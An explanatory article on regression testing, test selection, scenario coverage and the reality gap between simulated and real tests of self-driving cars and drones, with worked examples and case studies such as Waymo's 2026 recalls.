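A fixed test suite can't reveal differences between software versions in scenarios it doesn't contain. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes a way to search for such differences. The tester states how behaviour should change between two related scenarios, for example that adding rain shouldn't make the car pass closer to a pedestrian. For a scenario *s* and a change *q* to it, the function Δ*E*(*s*, *q*) measures how much more one version breaks this rule than the other. The search looks for values of *s* and *q* that make the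 difference large, which can reveal improvements as well as regressions.

### Running fewer tests, or running them in a better order

Large test suites take too long to run after every change. In February 2026, PX4's full set of automated checks took 60 minutes, and Ramon, a contributor to the project's forum, reported work to cut this to under 20 minutes. Teams can permanently remove redundant tests (minimization), choose a subset for a particular change (selection), or run the most promising tests first (prioritization).

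SDC-Scissor, the selection program in *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software*, uses features of a road's shape, such as its length and the sharpness of its bends, to predict whether a simulated car will leave its lane. It runs only the tests it predicts will fail. In a pool where about 5% of tests failed, finding ten failures took 84 minutes of simulation, compared with 141 minutes for random selection. These times exclude preparing the training data, which included about a week's work on the road features. In a related experiment with the same kind of pool, the program wrongly rejected 10 of 50 failing tests, and only 40 of the 300 tests it selected failed.

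The SDC-Scissor experiment didn't test whether the tool can detect regressions, because neither of the two driving programs had an earlier version. SDC-Scissor learns which roads made a particular driving program fail, but a regression appears on a road where the old version passed. If it is trained on the old version's results, it may skip the tests that would reveal a regression. It also performed worse when trained on one driving program and applied to the other.

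A simple safeguard is to run a random sample of the rejected tests on the new version. If all 300 tests in a sample pass, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate among the rejected tests.

*ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) compared five selection programs on 36 suites of recorded lane-keeping tests. The programs could learn from 80% of each suite and had to select tests from the rest. The table's last column is an estimate based on the published averages, which imply roughly 68 failing tests to find per suite.

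| Program | Tests selected | Share that failed | Simulation time per failure | Failing tests missed (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 88 | 38% | 156 s | 51% |
| DETOUR | 68 | 47% | 124 s | 53% |
| CertiFail | 48 | 52% | 129 s | 64% |
| Graph Selector | 72 | 54% | 116 s | 43% |
| DRVN Tool | 14 | 74% | 73 s | 85% |
| ITS4SDC | 68 | 80% | 65 s | 20% |

ITS4SDC, which uses the neural network from *An LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars* (2025), did best on both of the competition's measures of efficiency. DRVN Tool came second on both, although it probably missed most of the failures. The competition didn't score missed failures, so a program could do well by selecting only a few obvious ones.

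Prioritization avoids this problem as long as the team eventually runs the whole suite. *Single and Multi-objective Test Cases Prioritization for Self-driving Cars in Virtual Environments* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2021) presents SDC-Prioritizer, which puts quick tests on varied roads first. It doesn't need results from earlier versions, so it doesn't share SDC-Scissor's bias towards old failures. It reduced the time to find failures by 25.5% compared with a random order, but by only 3% compared with a simple greedy method that repeatedly picks the next most useful test. In the first 20% of the running time, it found about 63 more failures than the greedy method. That advantage matters most to a team that has to stop early, though the team will still miss any failures that only the remaining tests would reveal.

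Both programs evaluate a test using only its road. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also considers the vehicle's motion in determining what makes a test effective. It describes an earlier method that used speed, throttle and weather to look for scenarios likely to end in a collision.

### Could simulation have caught past bugs?

Engineers often assume that robot bugs appear only in the field. Timperley, Afzal and colleagues tested this assumption on ArduPilot in *Crashing simulated planes is cheap* (2018). They searched ArduPilot's development history for changes described as fixes, and two researchers independently checked the results. For each of the 228 bugs that remained, they recorded what it would take to trigger or observe it.

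| Requirement | Bugs (of 228) |
|---|---|
| Physical hardware | 10 |
| Several events at the same time | 13 |
| Particular surroundings, such as wind | 22 |
| A particular configuration | 81 |

By this count, 218 bugs (96%) needed no physical hardware, so a software simulation could in principle trigger them. Some were very simple. In one, arming a copter that was already armed prevented the pilot from arming it again later. The test for this bug consists of four commands: arm, arm, disarm, arm.

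The 96% is an upper estimate of what simulation could catch. The researchers classified most of the bugs by reading the code changes and ran the faulty version only in some cases. They often couldn't tell whether developers had found a bug in flight or in simulation, and bugs found in simulation would be reproducible there. Simple bugs may also be over-represented because they are easier for users to report.

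Faults in handling sensor data are a particular concern. *Avis* found that they made up 20% of the reported ArduPilot and PX4 bugs but 40% of those that caused crashes. Simulations in *A Study on Software Bugs in Unmanned Aircraft Systems* indicated that public bug records understate both the frequency and the effects of these faults.

A test suite catches a bug only if one of its tests creates the conditions that trigger it. More than a third of the ArduPilot bugs depended on a particular configuration, and a suite that always uses the default settings would miss most of these.

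### When the suite becomes the problem

Regression suites become outdated as the software changes, because they keep old scenarios that no longer challenge it. If a delivery drone's maker raises its wind limit from 8 to 12 metres per second, a thousand passes at 8 don't show whether the drone can handle the stronger winds. The suite also reflects the failures of earlier versions, so a new planner may fail in ways it doesn't test.

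Developers can also tune software to its own tests, even unintentionally. Suppose a team trains 20 versions that would each fail 5% of new scenarios, and chooses the one that does best on a suite of 200. If the versions fail independently, the chosen one will fail only about 2.4% of the suite on average, although it is no better than the others. The effect is stronger if the team also trains the software on the suite's scenarios.

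The usual way to keep developers from tuning their software to the test scenarios is to hide some of the scenarios from them, as the ICST competition did with its benchmark. Hidden scenarios become less useful with repeated use, because a team that keeps revising its software until it passes them is tuning to them too. New variants, such as those from Bug2Scenario, help show whether a fix works beyond the stored case.

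Updating the simulator can change test results even when the software under test stays the same. PX4's integration tests once required Gazebo Classic, an older version of Gazebo, and now run in PX4's own simulator, SIH. In February 2026, Ramon reported changing time limits and pauses that had followed the computer's clock to work with SIH's simulated time. The project had temporarily disabled its simulated tests of VTOL aircraft, which take off vertically and then fly like aeroplanes, so those tests couldn't catch regressions while developers made them more reliable.

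If a team changes the software under test and the simulator at the same time, a new failure could come from either, and a simulator change that makes tests easier to pass could hide a real regression. To separate the two causes, the team can first run the old software in both the old and the new simulator. Any consistent change in the pass/fail results then comes from the simulator. The team can then compare the old and new software in the new simulator alone.

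## Coverage: how much of the possible has been tested

A regression suite can pass in full and still test very little. Coverage measures how much a suite exercises, always relative to a set that somebody has defined:

coverage = members of the set that at least one test exercised / all members of the set.

The choice of set can greatly change the coverage figure. If a drone's maker divides winds of up to 12 metres per second into ten narrow bands and tests three of them, coverage is 30%. With three broad bands (light, moderate and strong), the same three flights could give 100%. Readers therefore can't interpret a figure such as "95% coverage" unless the developer says what the set contains.

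Coverage also doesn't show whether the tests passed. A suite can cover every member of its set and still fail half of its tests, and a single run counts a member as covered even if the test is flaky.

### Five kinds of coverage

| Kind | What the set contains | Example of a member | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code coverage | statements or branches of the program | the branch that starts a landing when GPS fails | behaviour that nobody wrote code for |
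| ODD coverage | conditions in the operational design domain | heavy rain | combinations and timing |
| Parameter combinations | combinations of values in a logical scenario | deep water on a 40 mph road | values between the chosen ones, and parameters left out |
| Situation coverage | situations the vehicle meets during a run | an oncoming car appears during a left turn | differences inside the software |
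| Required behaviours | items in the system's requirements | stopping for a school bus | behaviour that nobody thought to require |

Code coverage suits conventional flight software. Suppose a failsafe starts when

(battery low **or** GPS lost) **and** drone airborne.

Branch coverage needs only two tests here, one that starts the failsafe and one that doesn't. A stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. Four of the eight possible combinations are enough for that.

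Code coverage is almost useless for a neural network. The network performs the same multiplications on every image, so one photograph of an empty road can exercise nearly all of its code.

A run can count towards ODD coverage without covering the situation it was written to test. A run in heavy rain counts towards ODD coverage whatever happens in it, but if the car arrives after a scripted crossing pedestrian has left, the run doesn't count towards situation coverage of that encounter. Under situation coverage, two drones in the same gust still count as equivalent, even if only one drone's estimator has just reset.

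A developer can also weight the conditions by how often they occur. This makes the coverage figure more relevant to risk, but rare conditions then hardly affect it. If a fleet drives 200 million miles a year and its developer has tested the conditions that make up 99.9% of that driving, the fleet will still drive 200,000 miles a year in untested conditions.

### Covering every pair of values

Ten parameters with five values each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. At a minute per simulation, running them all would take one computer more than 18 years. Combinatorial testing instead covers every combination of values within each small group of parameters, such as each pair. There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten parameters, and each two have 25 combinations of values, which makes 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs of values to cover. A single test covers 45 of them.

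Each parameter has five values, so any two parameters have 25 pairs of values. A test can contain only one of those pairs, so at least 25 tests are necessary. A simple way of constructing the tests needs 45.

1. For each choice of *a* and *b* from 0 to 4, give the first five parameters the values *a*, *b*, *a* + *b*, *a* + 2*b* and *a* + 3*b*, subtracting 5 from any result until it is below 5. This makes 25 tests. Any two of the five values determine *a* and *b*, so every pair of values among these parameters appears exactly once.
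2. In the same 25 tests, let the sixth parameter copy the first, the seventh copy the second, and so on. The only pairs still missing are those in which a parameter and its copy have different values.
3. Add 20 tests in which the first five parameters all have the value *c* and the other five all have a different value *d*.

Search programs can find slightly smaller sets. By comparison, 45 random tests would miss about 16% of the pairs on average.

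Now suppose the first three parameters are these.

| Value | Water on the road | Speed limit | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 20 mph | low sun |
| 1 | damp surface | 25 mph | full daylight |
| 2 | puddles | 30 mph | dusk |
| 3 | shallow flood | 35 mph | night, street lights |
| 4 | deep flood | 40 mph | night, no lights |

Suppose also that the car has a fault. In low sun, deep water reflects the sky, and the car mistakes it for dry road until it is close. At 25 mph the car can still stop, but at 40 mph it can't. The 45 tests include deep water in low sun at 25 mph, and the car stops. They include low sun at 40 mph on a damp road, where the car doesn't need to stop. They also include deep water at 40 mph, but only at night, when the car's lidar detects the water early enough. The car passes with every pair of these conditions, but no test combines deep water, low sun and 40 mph, which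 is when it would fail.

However carefully the pairs are chosen, 45 tests can miss a fault that depends on three values. The ten parameters have 15,000 combinations of three values, and each test contains 120 of them, so 45 tests cover at most 36%. Covering them all takes at least 125 tests, which is still very few compared with the 9.8 million possible tests, but those could still miss a fault that depends on four values.

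Some pairs count as covered although the software never encountered them. If a drone correctly stays on the ground in a gale, the test can't show how it handles an obstacle further along the route. The tester then has to repeat the obstacle in a wind in which the drone will fly. The five chosen values may also be too far apart. Surrealist's drone flew safely past a wide gap and a narrow one but crashed at a width in between.

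### Does higher coverage find more faults?

The best-known evidence for combinatorial testing comes from conventional software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, examined how many conditions had to combine to trigger known faults. One or two conditions were enough to trigger 97% of the faults in medical devices, 93% in a NASA database, 76% in a web browser and 70% in a web server. No fault in these four sets needed more than six.

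These percentages support testing pairs first and then triples. They may be too optimistic for vehicles, because a web server's settings have distinct values, whereas a collision can depend on a half-second difference in timing. They also cover only known faults.

Evidence for code coverage is weaker. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs and counted how many artificial faults each suite detected. Suites with higher coverage found more faults, but mostly because they contained more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and faults detected was low to moderate.

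For neural networks, researchers have proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test activates strongly. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada et al., 2020) found that increasing this coverage tended to produce less natural images and reveal fewer defects.

It is much harder to establish whether higher scenario coverage leads to fewer crashes on the road. A managing director in Japan told Song and colleagues that developers rarely share comparable results, sensor configurations or evaluation procedures. Outsiders therefore can't check whether companies with higher coverage have safer cars. Higher coverage could even result in more crashes, because tests spread evenly over scenario types can miss faults in common situations, as they do in Zhao and colleagues' model.

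Coverage is most useful for finding gaps in testing. If a tester lists a drone's configurations and finds that the test suite has used only the default one, they know which others to add.

### What a covered point says about its neighbours

No test suite can cover every speed and distance, so testers assume that a pass at one point is evidence about nearby points. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* argues that this assumption is unjustified for most driving software, and identifies two properties the software would need to justify it.

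The first is rationality, which means that software that passes a difficult test also passes easier ones of the same kind. In the parked van scenario, the pedestrian might appear from 8 to 40 metres ahead. If a pass at one distance guaranteed a pass at every longer distance, the tester could find the shortest safe distance to the nearest metre in at most six tests, by halving the remaining range each time. Without that guarantee, the tester has to try all 33 distances.

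Software is determinate if, whenever it completes a manoeuvre from one state, it would also complete it from every state it passed through on the way. A car that starts 100 metres from a junction and turns safely might be travelling at 30 km/h when it is 30 metres away. If its software is determinate, it would also pass a test that started in that state, so one long run could cover many starting states. Software that chooses a different manoeuvre when it starts from the nearer point is not determinate.

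Most of the eight open autopilots in the paper's experiments lacked these properties, which badly weakens any claim that a tested point represents a whole region. Coverage can still be used to list the conditions nobody has tested, because that list doesn't depend on how the software makes its decisions.

The paper also criticises some tests as impossible for the car to pass and others as too easy, such as a green light that the car can drive through without changing speed. A careful car and a reckless one would both pass that test, so green lights would count as covered without any evidence that the software responds to them.

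The paper's analysis covers only "nominal conditions", in which all road users obey the rules and there are no temporary construction sites. This limit is a reasonable way to keep the analysis manageable, but even complete coverage of these conditions would provide no evidence about roadworks.

### How testers decide they have done enough

Song and colleagues interviewed nine testing experts, none of whom described an established method for deciding when scenario coverage is enough. Two used coverage and performance measures to decide whether to continue. One of them, a system analyst in Sweden, also organised the evidence in a safety case, but found that doing so didn't settle what level of safety was enough.

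Both also described a criterion called data saturation, under which a team keeps driving until it has collected enough data and the car's behaviour stays consistent with expectations as the mileage grows. The analyst found it hard to say how much data is enough. Consistent behaviour is also weak evidence that testing is complete if the cars keep driving the same routes in the same season.

Other interviewees focused on enlarging the set of scenarios. A tester in China described adding scenarios from road data and generators, and sorting them by environment and driving conditions. An engineering manager in Belgium warned that automatically generated critical scenarios can become unrealistic, in which case they would raise the coverage figure without making the tests more relevant.

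Seven of the nine interviewees came from the researchers' existing contacts, so their views may not be typical of the industry. Still, if a widely accepted method existed, at least one of nine people at nine companies would probably have mentioned it.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Data saturation becomes more precise if the team counts how often new types of scenario still appear. Suppose a developer sorts 10,000 recorded encounters into types and finds 400 types, of which 50 appeared exactly once and 25 exactly twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next encounter belongs to a new type is

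number of types seen once / number of encounters = 50/10,000 = 0.5%.

An encounter removed at random from the data can stand in for the next one to arrive. Its type is missing from the remaining data only if it was the sole example of that type, which was true of 50 of the 10,000 encounters. The estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is therefore 0.5%, with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points.

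A related formula, known as Chao1, gives an approximate lower limit for the number of types still unseen:

(types seen once)² / (2 × types seen twice) = 50²/(2 × 25) = 50.

If the developer tests all 400 known types, it covers 100% of known types but at most about 89% of all types (400 of 450). The tested types make up about 99.5% of encounters, so a fleet with a million encounters a year would have about 5,000 encounters a year with types the developer had never tested.

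The estimate assumes that future encounters come independently from the same mix as past ones. A developer can't use data from a dry winter to estimate how many new types will appear in spring storms, and the mix changes immediately when a service starts using freeways. The estimate also depends on how finely the developer divides the types. If "standing water" is a single type, a deep flood on a fast road doesn't count as new. Even a correct estimate gives only the frequency of unseen types, not how dangerous they are.

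For hazards that have never appeared in any data, a developer can estimate how many are missing by comparing independent lists. Suppose one team of experts lists 60 hazards, another lists 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all hazards, there are about 100 in total. The two lists together contain 80, so about 20 are missing. The true number is usually higher, because both teams tend to think of the same obvious hazards.

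### The flooded road in San Antonio

Waymo's recalls in 2026 show how hard it is to judge coverage from outside. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes how an empty car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. According to The Washington Times (2026), this happened in San Antonio, and the flood swept the car away without injuring anyone.

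The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the event, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive. NHTSA's 11 May letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), noted that the final remedy was still being developed and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

The interim remedy removes some conditions from the ODD. This probably reduces the risk immediately, but it also raises ODD coverage without any new tests, because the ODD now contains fewer conditions. The cars' safety in floods then depends on whether the new controls recognise in time that a road might flood.

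Waymo published a simulation of a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture two months before one of its vehicles drove into a flooded road, so the company knew of the hazard. But a cul-de-sac is a slow street, and a Waymo spokesperson quoted in The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) described the problem as specific to higher-speed roadways. If a test plan had only one entry for floods, testers could have marked it as covered after tests on slow streets alone.

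The public record doesn't show whether that happened. When Waymo announced the flooded street, it reported no test result for the driving software. Its recall report doesn't mention earlier testing and leaves the field for the cause blank. The company may never have simulated deep water on a 40 mph road, which would be a gap in coverage. It may have simulated it and seen the car stop, in which case the simulator missed a real failure. Or it may have seen the car drive in, and either accepted the risk or used a rule that required the car only to slow down. More scenarios would help in the first case but might make no difference in the other two.

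### Closed lanes, again and again

The construction-zone recall in June covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 entries into freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, cars drove past signs that closed the ramps. In the San Francisco Bay Area, they drove between the cones that closed a lane, because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

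The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards and slows the car when it may already be inside one. Waymo began installing it on 16 June, started returning cars to freeways on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June. The problem came back in the autumn (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*; Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

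| Dates in 2026 | Reported entries | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | limits on freeway driving until Waymo changed its operations |
| 18 May | 7 | limits on freeway driving, then the June software |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | another software update on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | California bans Waymo from its freeways |

The ban took effect on 11 November, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles. In late November it was still working on a remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events in the autumn, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

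The Bay Area failures may be an example of a missing pair. A suite could test construction zones and other hazards separately but never make the software choose between them. A second recall on the same day involved another unusual combination. A Waymo car had followed a police officer's directions at a junction, something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. A suite that tested visible officers and blocked views only separately would not cover this event.

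Waymo hasn't said which tests the June software passed before release. The 13 entries before that release fell within 38 days, and the 11 in the autumn fell within 40. This doesn't show that the software had no effect, because the fleet had grown, its freeway mileage for the two periods isn't public, and the June report mentions "other events" that it doesn't list.

The clustering of these entries would also distort a Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next entry involves a new type of closure. Suppose an analyst treats each of the three dates in April and May as a separate type. If the analyst counts cars, the types appear one, five and seven times. Only one of the 13 observations is the sole example of its type, so the estimate is 1/13, or about 8%. But cars that drive into the same closure on the same night aren't independent observations. If the analyst counts dates instead,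 each type appears once, and the estimate is 100%. Three dates are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the second figure correctly reflects that Waymo had seen very few kinds of closure go wrong.

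## Whether simulated verdicts agree with reality

The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulated run and in the corresponding real one. It can appear in the sensor readings, the vehicle's motion, the behaviour of the whole system or the verdict. For example, if Waymo simulated deep water on a fast road before the San Antonio flood and the simulated car stopped, the simulated verdict was wrong.

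Suppose a test requires a car to stay at least a metre from a pedestrian. The real car comes within 0.9 metres and fails, but the simulated car stays 1.3 metres away and passes. The developer makes the simulated asphalt look more realistic, but the clearance doesn't change because the software had already detected the pedestrian. A better tyre model reduces the clearance to 1.2 metres, and adding the delay of the real brakes reduces it to 1.05. The simulated images, physics and car behaviour are all closer to reality, but the verdict is still wrong. A crude simulator that put the car 0.5 metres from the pedestrian would have given the correct verdict.

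Fidelity therefore means little unless the developer specifies which property the simulator reproduces and for what purpose. The testers Song and colleagues interviewed thought a simulator could be adequate for testing planning or control but unsuitable for testing perception or hardware timing.

### False alarms and missed failures

A simulator can give a wrong verdict by showing a failure that does not occur in reality (a false alarm) or by not showing one that does (a missed failure).

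| | Fails in reality | Passes in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fails in simulation** | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| **Passes in simulation** | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| **Total** | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Sixty of the simulator's 100 alarms correspond to real failures, so it catches 75% of the 80 real failures. The simulated and real verdicts agree in 94% of scenarios, but that figure is of little use because a simulator that passed every scenario would agree with reality in 92%.

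Few developers could afford 1,000 track tests. Most would repeat only the 100 simulated failures, which fills in the first row of the table and leaves the second blank. The first row is the same whether 20 or 240 of the 900 simulated passes would fail on the track, but simulation catches 75% of real failures in the first case and 20% in the second. The experiment with confetti and a torch on Apollo's sensors had this limitation.

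To estimate the second figure, the developer has to test some simulated passes physically. A random sample of 90 would contain about two failures. Finding two would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with about 2 to 70 missed failures among the 900 passes, so the simulator might catch anywhere from 46% to 96% of real failures.

### What researchers measure

Lambertenghi and colleagues' October 2026 survey of 235 studies shows that research seldom checks whether simulated and real tests give the same verdict. Of these studies, 179 try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, and 56 only measure it. A study can have several targets, and the most common are the realism of scenarios and other road users (109 studies) and perception (105), followed by the vehicle's own behaviour and planning (62). Only seven studies target localization.

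Nearly all the studies (222) report some kind of validation, and 132 compare simulation directly with reality. They differ in what they compare.

| What the study measures | Studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data, or what perception makes of them | 107 |
| The system's behaviour, such as its path and speed | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration and steering | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

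Only 61 studies use at least two of these four kinds of measure, nine use at least three, and three use all four. Eight report how often tests passed or failed, or how often a human took over. Even a study that uses all four kinds may not trace an error in the images to a changed verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore want shared benchmarks in which every scenario has been run both in simulation and physically, with all four cells of the table published. Outsiders can rarely work out the cells, because 188 of the studies released no code or data.

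### The same laps in simulation and on a track

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella published enough data in *Mind the Gap!* (2021) to fill in such a table. They drove a 1:16 scale car round an 11-metre indoor track and built a copy of the track and camera in a simulator. Three neural networks steered the car. Each had two versions, one trained on 30 real laps and the other on 30 simulated laps, and all six versions could drive 50 laps without leaving the track.

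The researchers then disturbed the camera images during the drive with 19 effects, such as blur, fog and changed brightness, each at five strengths. Testing three networks this way produced 285 pairs of laps. The results below are inferred from the researchers' counts.

| | Real car leaves the track | Real car stays on it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulated car leaves the track** | 181 | 18 | 199 |
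| **Simulated car stays on it** | 25 | 61 | 86 |
| **Total** | 206 | 79 | 285 |

(The paper gives the number of simulated passes as 86 in one place and 88 in another, so some cells may be slightly off.)

About 91% of the failures in simulation also occurred in reality, and simulation caught about 88% of the real failures. These figures make the simulation look more accurate than it is, because the disturbances were so strong that most laps failed both in simulation and in reality. Of the laps that passed in simulation, 29% failed in reality, which matters more to a developer who wants to rely on a pass. The paper reports agreement of nearly 60% because it also required the failures to be equally severe and to happen in the same part of the track.

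The simulator overestimated success under some disturbances and underestimated it under others. With altered brightness, contrast or colour saturation, 18 of 45 simulated laps succeeded, but only 7 real laps did. With adversarial patterns, which are small changes to the image computed to mislead the network, 4 of 36 simulated laps succeeded, while 14 real laps did. A developer therefore can't correct this simulator's results by making every test stricter.

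On undisturbed laps, the distributions of steering angles in simulation and the real world were statistically indistinguishable, but the distributions of the cars' positions in the lane differed. A tester who compared only the steering angles would have concluded that the simulator was accurate.

The researchers also looked for a way to find missed failures with fewer repeat tests. They had each network process every image several times with random parts of the network switched off, and used the spread of its answers to measure uncertainty. Repeating only the 42 simulated passes with above-median uncertainty would have found 21 of the 25 missed failures, compared with about 12 for a random choice of 42. They chose uncertainty after finding that lane position was not a useful guide, so the result needs to be confirmed on new data.

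The real and simulated cars ran differently trained versions of each network, so some of the disagreement may come from the training rather than the simulator.

### A full-size car and a hesitant pedestrian

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues tested a full-size Lincoln running Apollo. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and walked on. The team simulated 1,294 variants in a detailed copy of a Californian test track. In 2% of them, the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which counted as unsafe. The team then ran seven of the variants on the real track, with a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian.

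| Simulated result | Variants | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe, but close to unsafe variants | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Unlike many studies, this one ran simulated passes in the real world, and 14 of the 15 runs (93%) were safe. Because failures were so rare, simulation could still have missed most of the unsafe variants. If the same rates held for all 1,294 variants, simulation would have correctly flagged about 16 unsafe ones and missed about 85. The number missed is probably much lower, because the team deliberately chose passes near the failures. The estimate is also imprecise because it rests on one unsafe run in 15, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 0.2% to 32%.

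The track results varied too. In one variant, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs, perhaps partly because staff started the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. Both unsafe variants passed in some runs and failed in others. A real test can therefore be as flaky as a simulated one, and comparing one run of each would count the track's variation as part of the reality gap. More runs would have helped, but about eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day to do around 25 runs.

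### Replacing simulated parts with real ones

To find out which part of a simulator causes the wrong verdicts, engineers can replace the parts one at a time. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this with a small car that carried a camera and a depth sensor. They compared four set-ups:

- software-in-the-loop
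- vehicle-in-the-loop, with a real car that received simulated sensor data
- mixed reality, with a real car whose real sensor data had virtual objects drawn into them
- a real car among real obstacles.

In some runs, an end-to-end network steered using camera images. In others, modular software detected obstacles with the depth sensor. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or off the road.

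| Scenario and software | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles on straights, either software | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles in and just after bends, end-to-end | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles in and just after bends, modular | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room, end-to-end | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
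| Unfamiliar room, modular | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The fully simulated set-up raised false alarms about the end-to-end network in the first room and missed all of its failures in the second.

Vehicle-in-the-loop testing made the physics more accurate but did not correct the verdict. Given the same throttle commands, the simulated car had travelled 30% too far, and using a real car removed almost all of this error. The end-to-end network still failed all five runs that it passed in reality, because its input images were still simulated. Its path was also slightly further from the real one than it had been with the simulated car.

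To find out why the modular software failed, the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. Neither the real nor the simulated car then failed in eight runs. The real car's failures had therefore come from perception, and the simulation had not reproduced them because its depth data was too clean.

Mixed reality matched the real number of failures in every row, which makes it the best supported remedy discussed here, but the evidence is still thin. With eight runs each, a difference between two failures and four could easily be chance, and even a difference between none and four has a *p*-value of about 0.08. The virtual objects also lined up less well with real ones at greater distances. With two obstacles, the overlap between their virtual and real outlines fell from 75% at 40 centimetres to 29% at 160. A car on a road has to detect obstacles tens of metres away,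 so the method would need much more accurate alignment there. Mixed reality also needs a real vehicle, runs no faster than real time, and still depends on a model of how the virtual pedestrians behave.

### When two simulators disagree

Trying the software in a second simulator costs far less than a track test. If the verdicts differ, at least one simulator must be wrong, although the comparison doesn't show which. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* gives an example in which a lane-keeping system drives the same 70-metre road with three bends in three simulators. It stays in its lane in Udacity's simulator but leaves it in Donkey and BeamNG.

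Expensive simulators also give different results from one another. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) repeated driver-assistance tests in PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, two physics-based simulators used in industry. Stocco and colleagues describe the agreement between the results as low.

Some researchers trust a failure only if it occurs in several simulators. In the worked example of 1,000 scenarios, suppose a second simulator makes errors at the same rates as the first, but independently.

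| Rule for raising an alarm | Real failures caught | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| The first simulator shows a failure | 75% | 60% |
| Both simulators show a failure | 56% | 96% |
| Either simulator shows a failure | 94% | 49% |

Requiring both simulators to report a failure removes nearly all the false alarms but misses more real failures, so it suits a team with little time to investigate. A team worried about missed failures should investigate alarms from either simulator. Neither rule helps when both simulators make the same error. If both leave out the glare of a low sun, for example, they will both pass a vehicle that fails in that glare.

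The benefit of requiring simulators to agree on a failure has mostly been measured against other simulators rather than the real world. *Simulator Ensembles* presents MultiSim, which searches for roads on which the car fails in two simulators at once. The paper counts a failure as valid if the car fails in all three simulators in the study. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% when the results of two separate searches were pooled and 47% when a search used a single simulator. The comparison favours the pairs, because their failures had already appeared in two of the three simulators. The choice of pair also mattered greatly. With BeamNG and Donkey, 98% to 99% of failures were valid for two of the driving networks but only 25% for the third.

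*Two is Better Than One* (2023) found that two general-purpose simulators together predicted failures better than either did alone. But those failures occurred in a third simulator, a digital twin of a small car. Few studies have tested whether agreement between simulators predicts what a physical car does.

### Calibrating a simulator from logs

Calibration means adjusting a simulator until it reproduces recorded drives or flights. The simplest version puts measured values into the scenario. Fremont and colleagues took the pedestrian dummy's timing from four track runs, entered it into the simulator and ran each case five times. The simulated paths differed from the real one by 0.9 to 1.4 metres on average, and from one another by only 0.2 to 0.4 metres. The dummy's timing and random variation therefore don't explain most of the gap. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one,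 possibly because the simulator misrepresented the effect of a slight slope.

A program can close such a gap between simulation and reality by adjusting more of the simulation, as Surrealist did when it matched a real drone flight using a simulated box much shorter than the real container. A close match after tuning shows that the simulator can reproduce that flight, but not that it could have predicted it.

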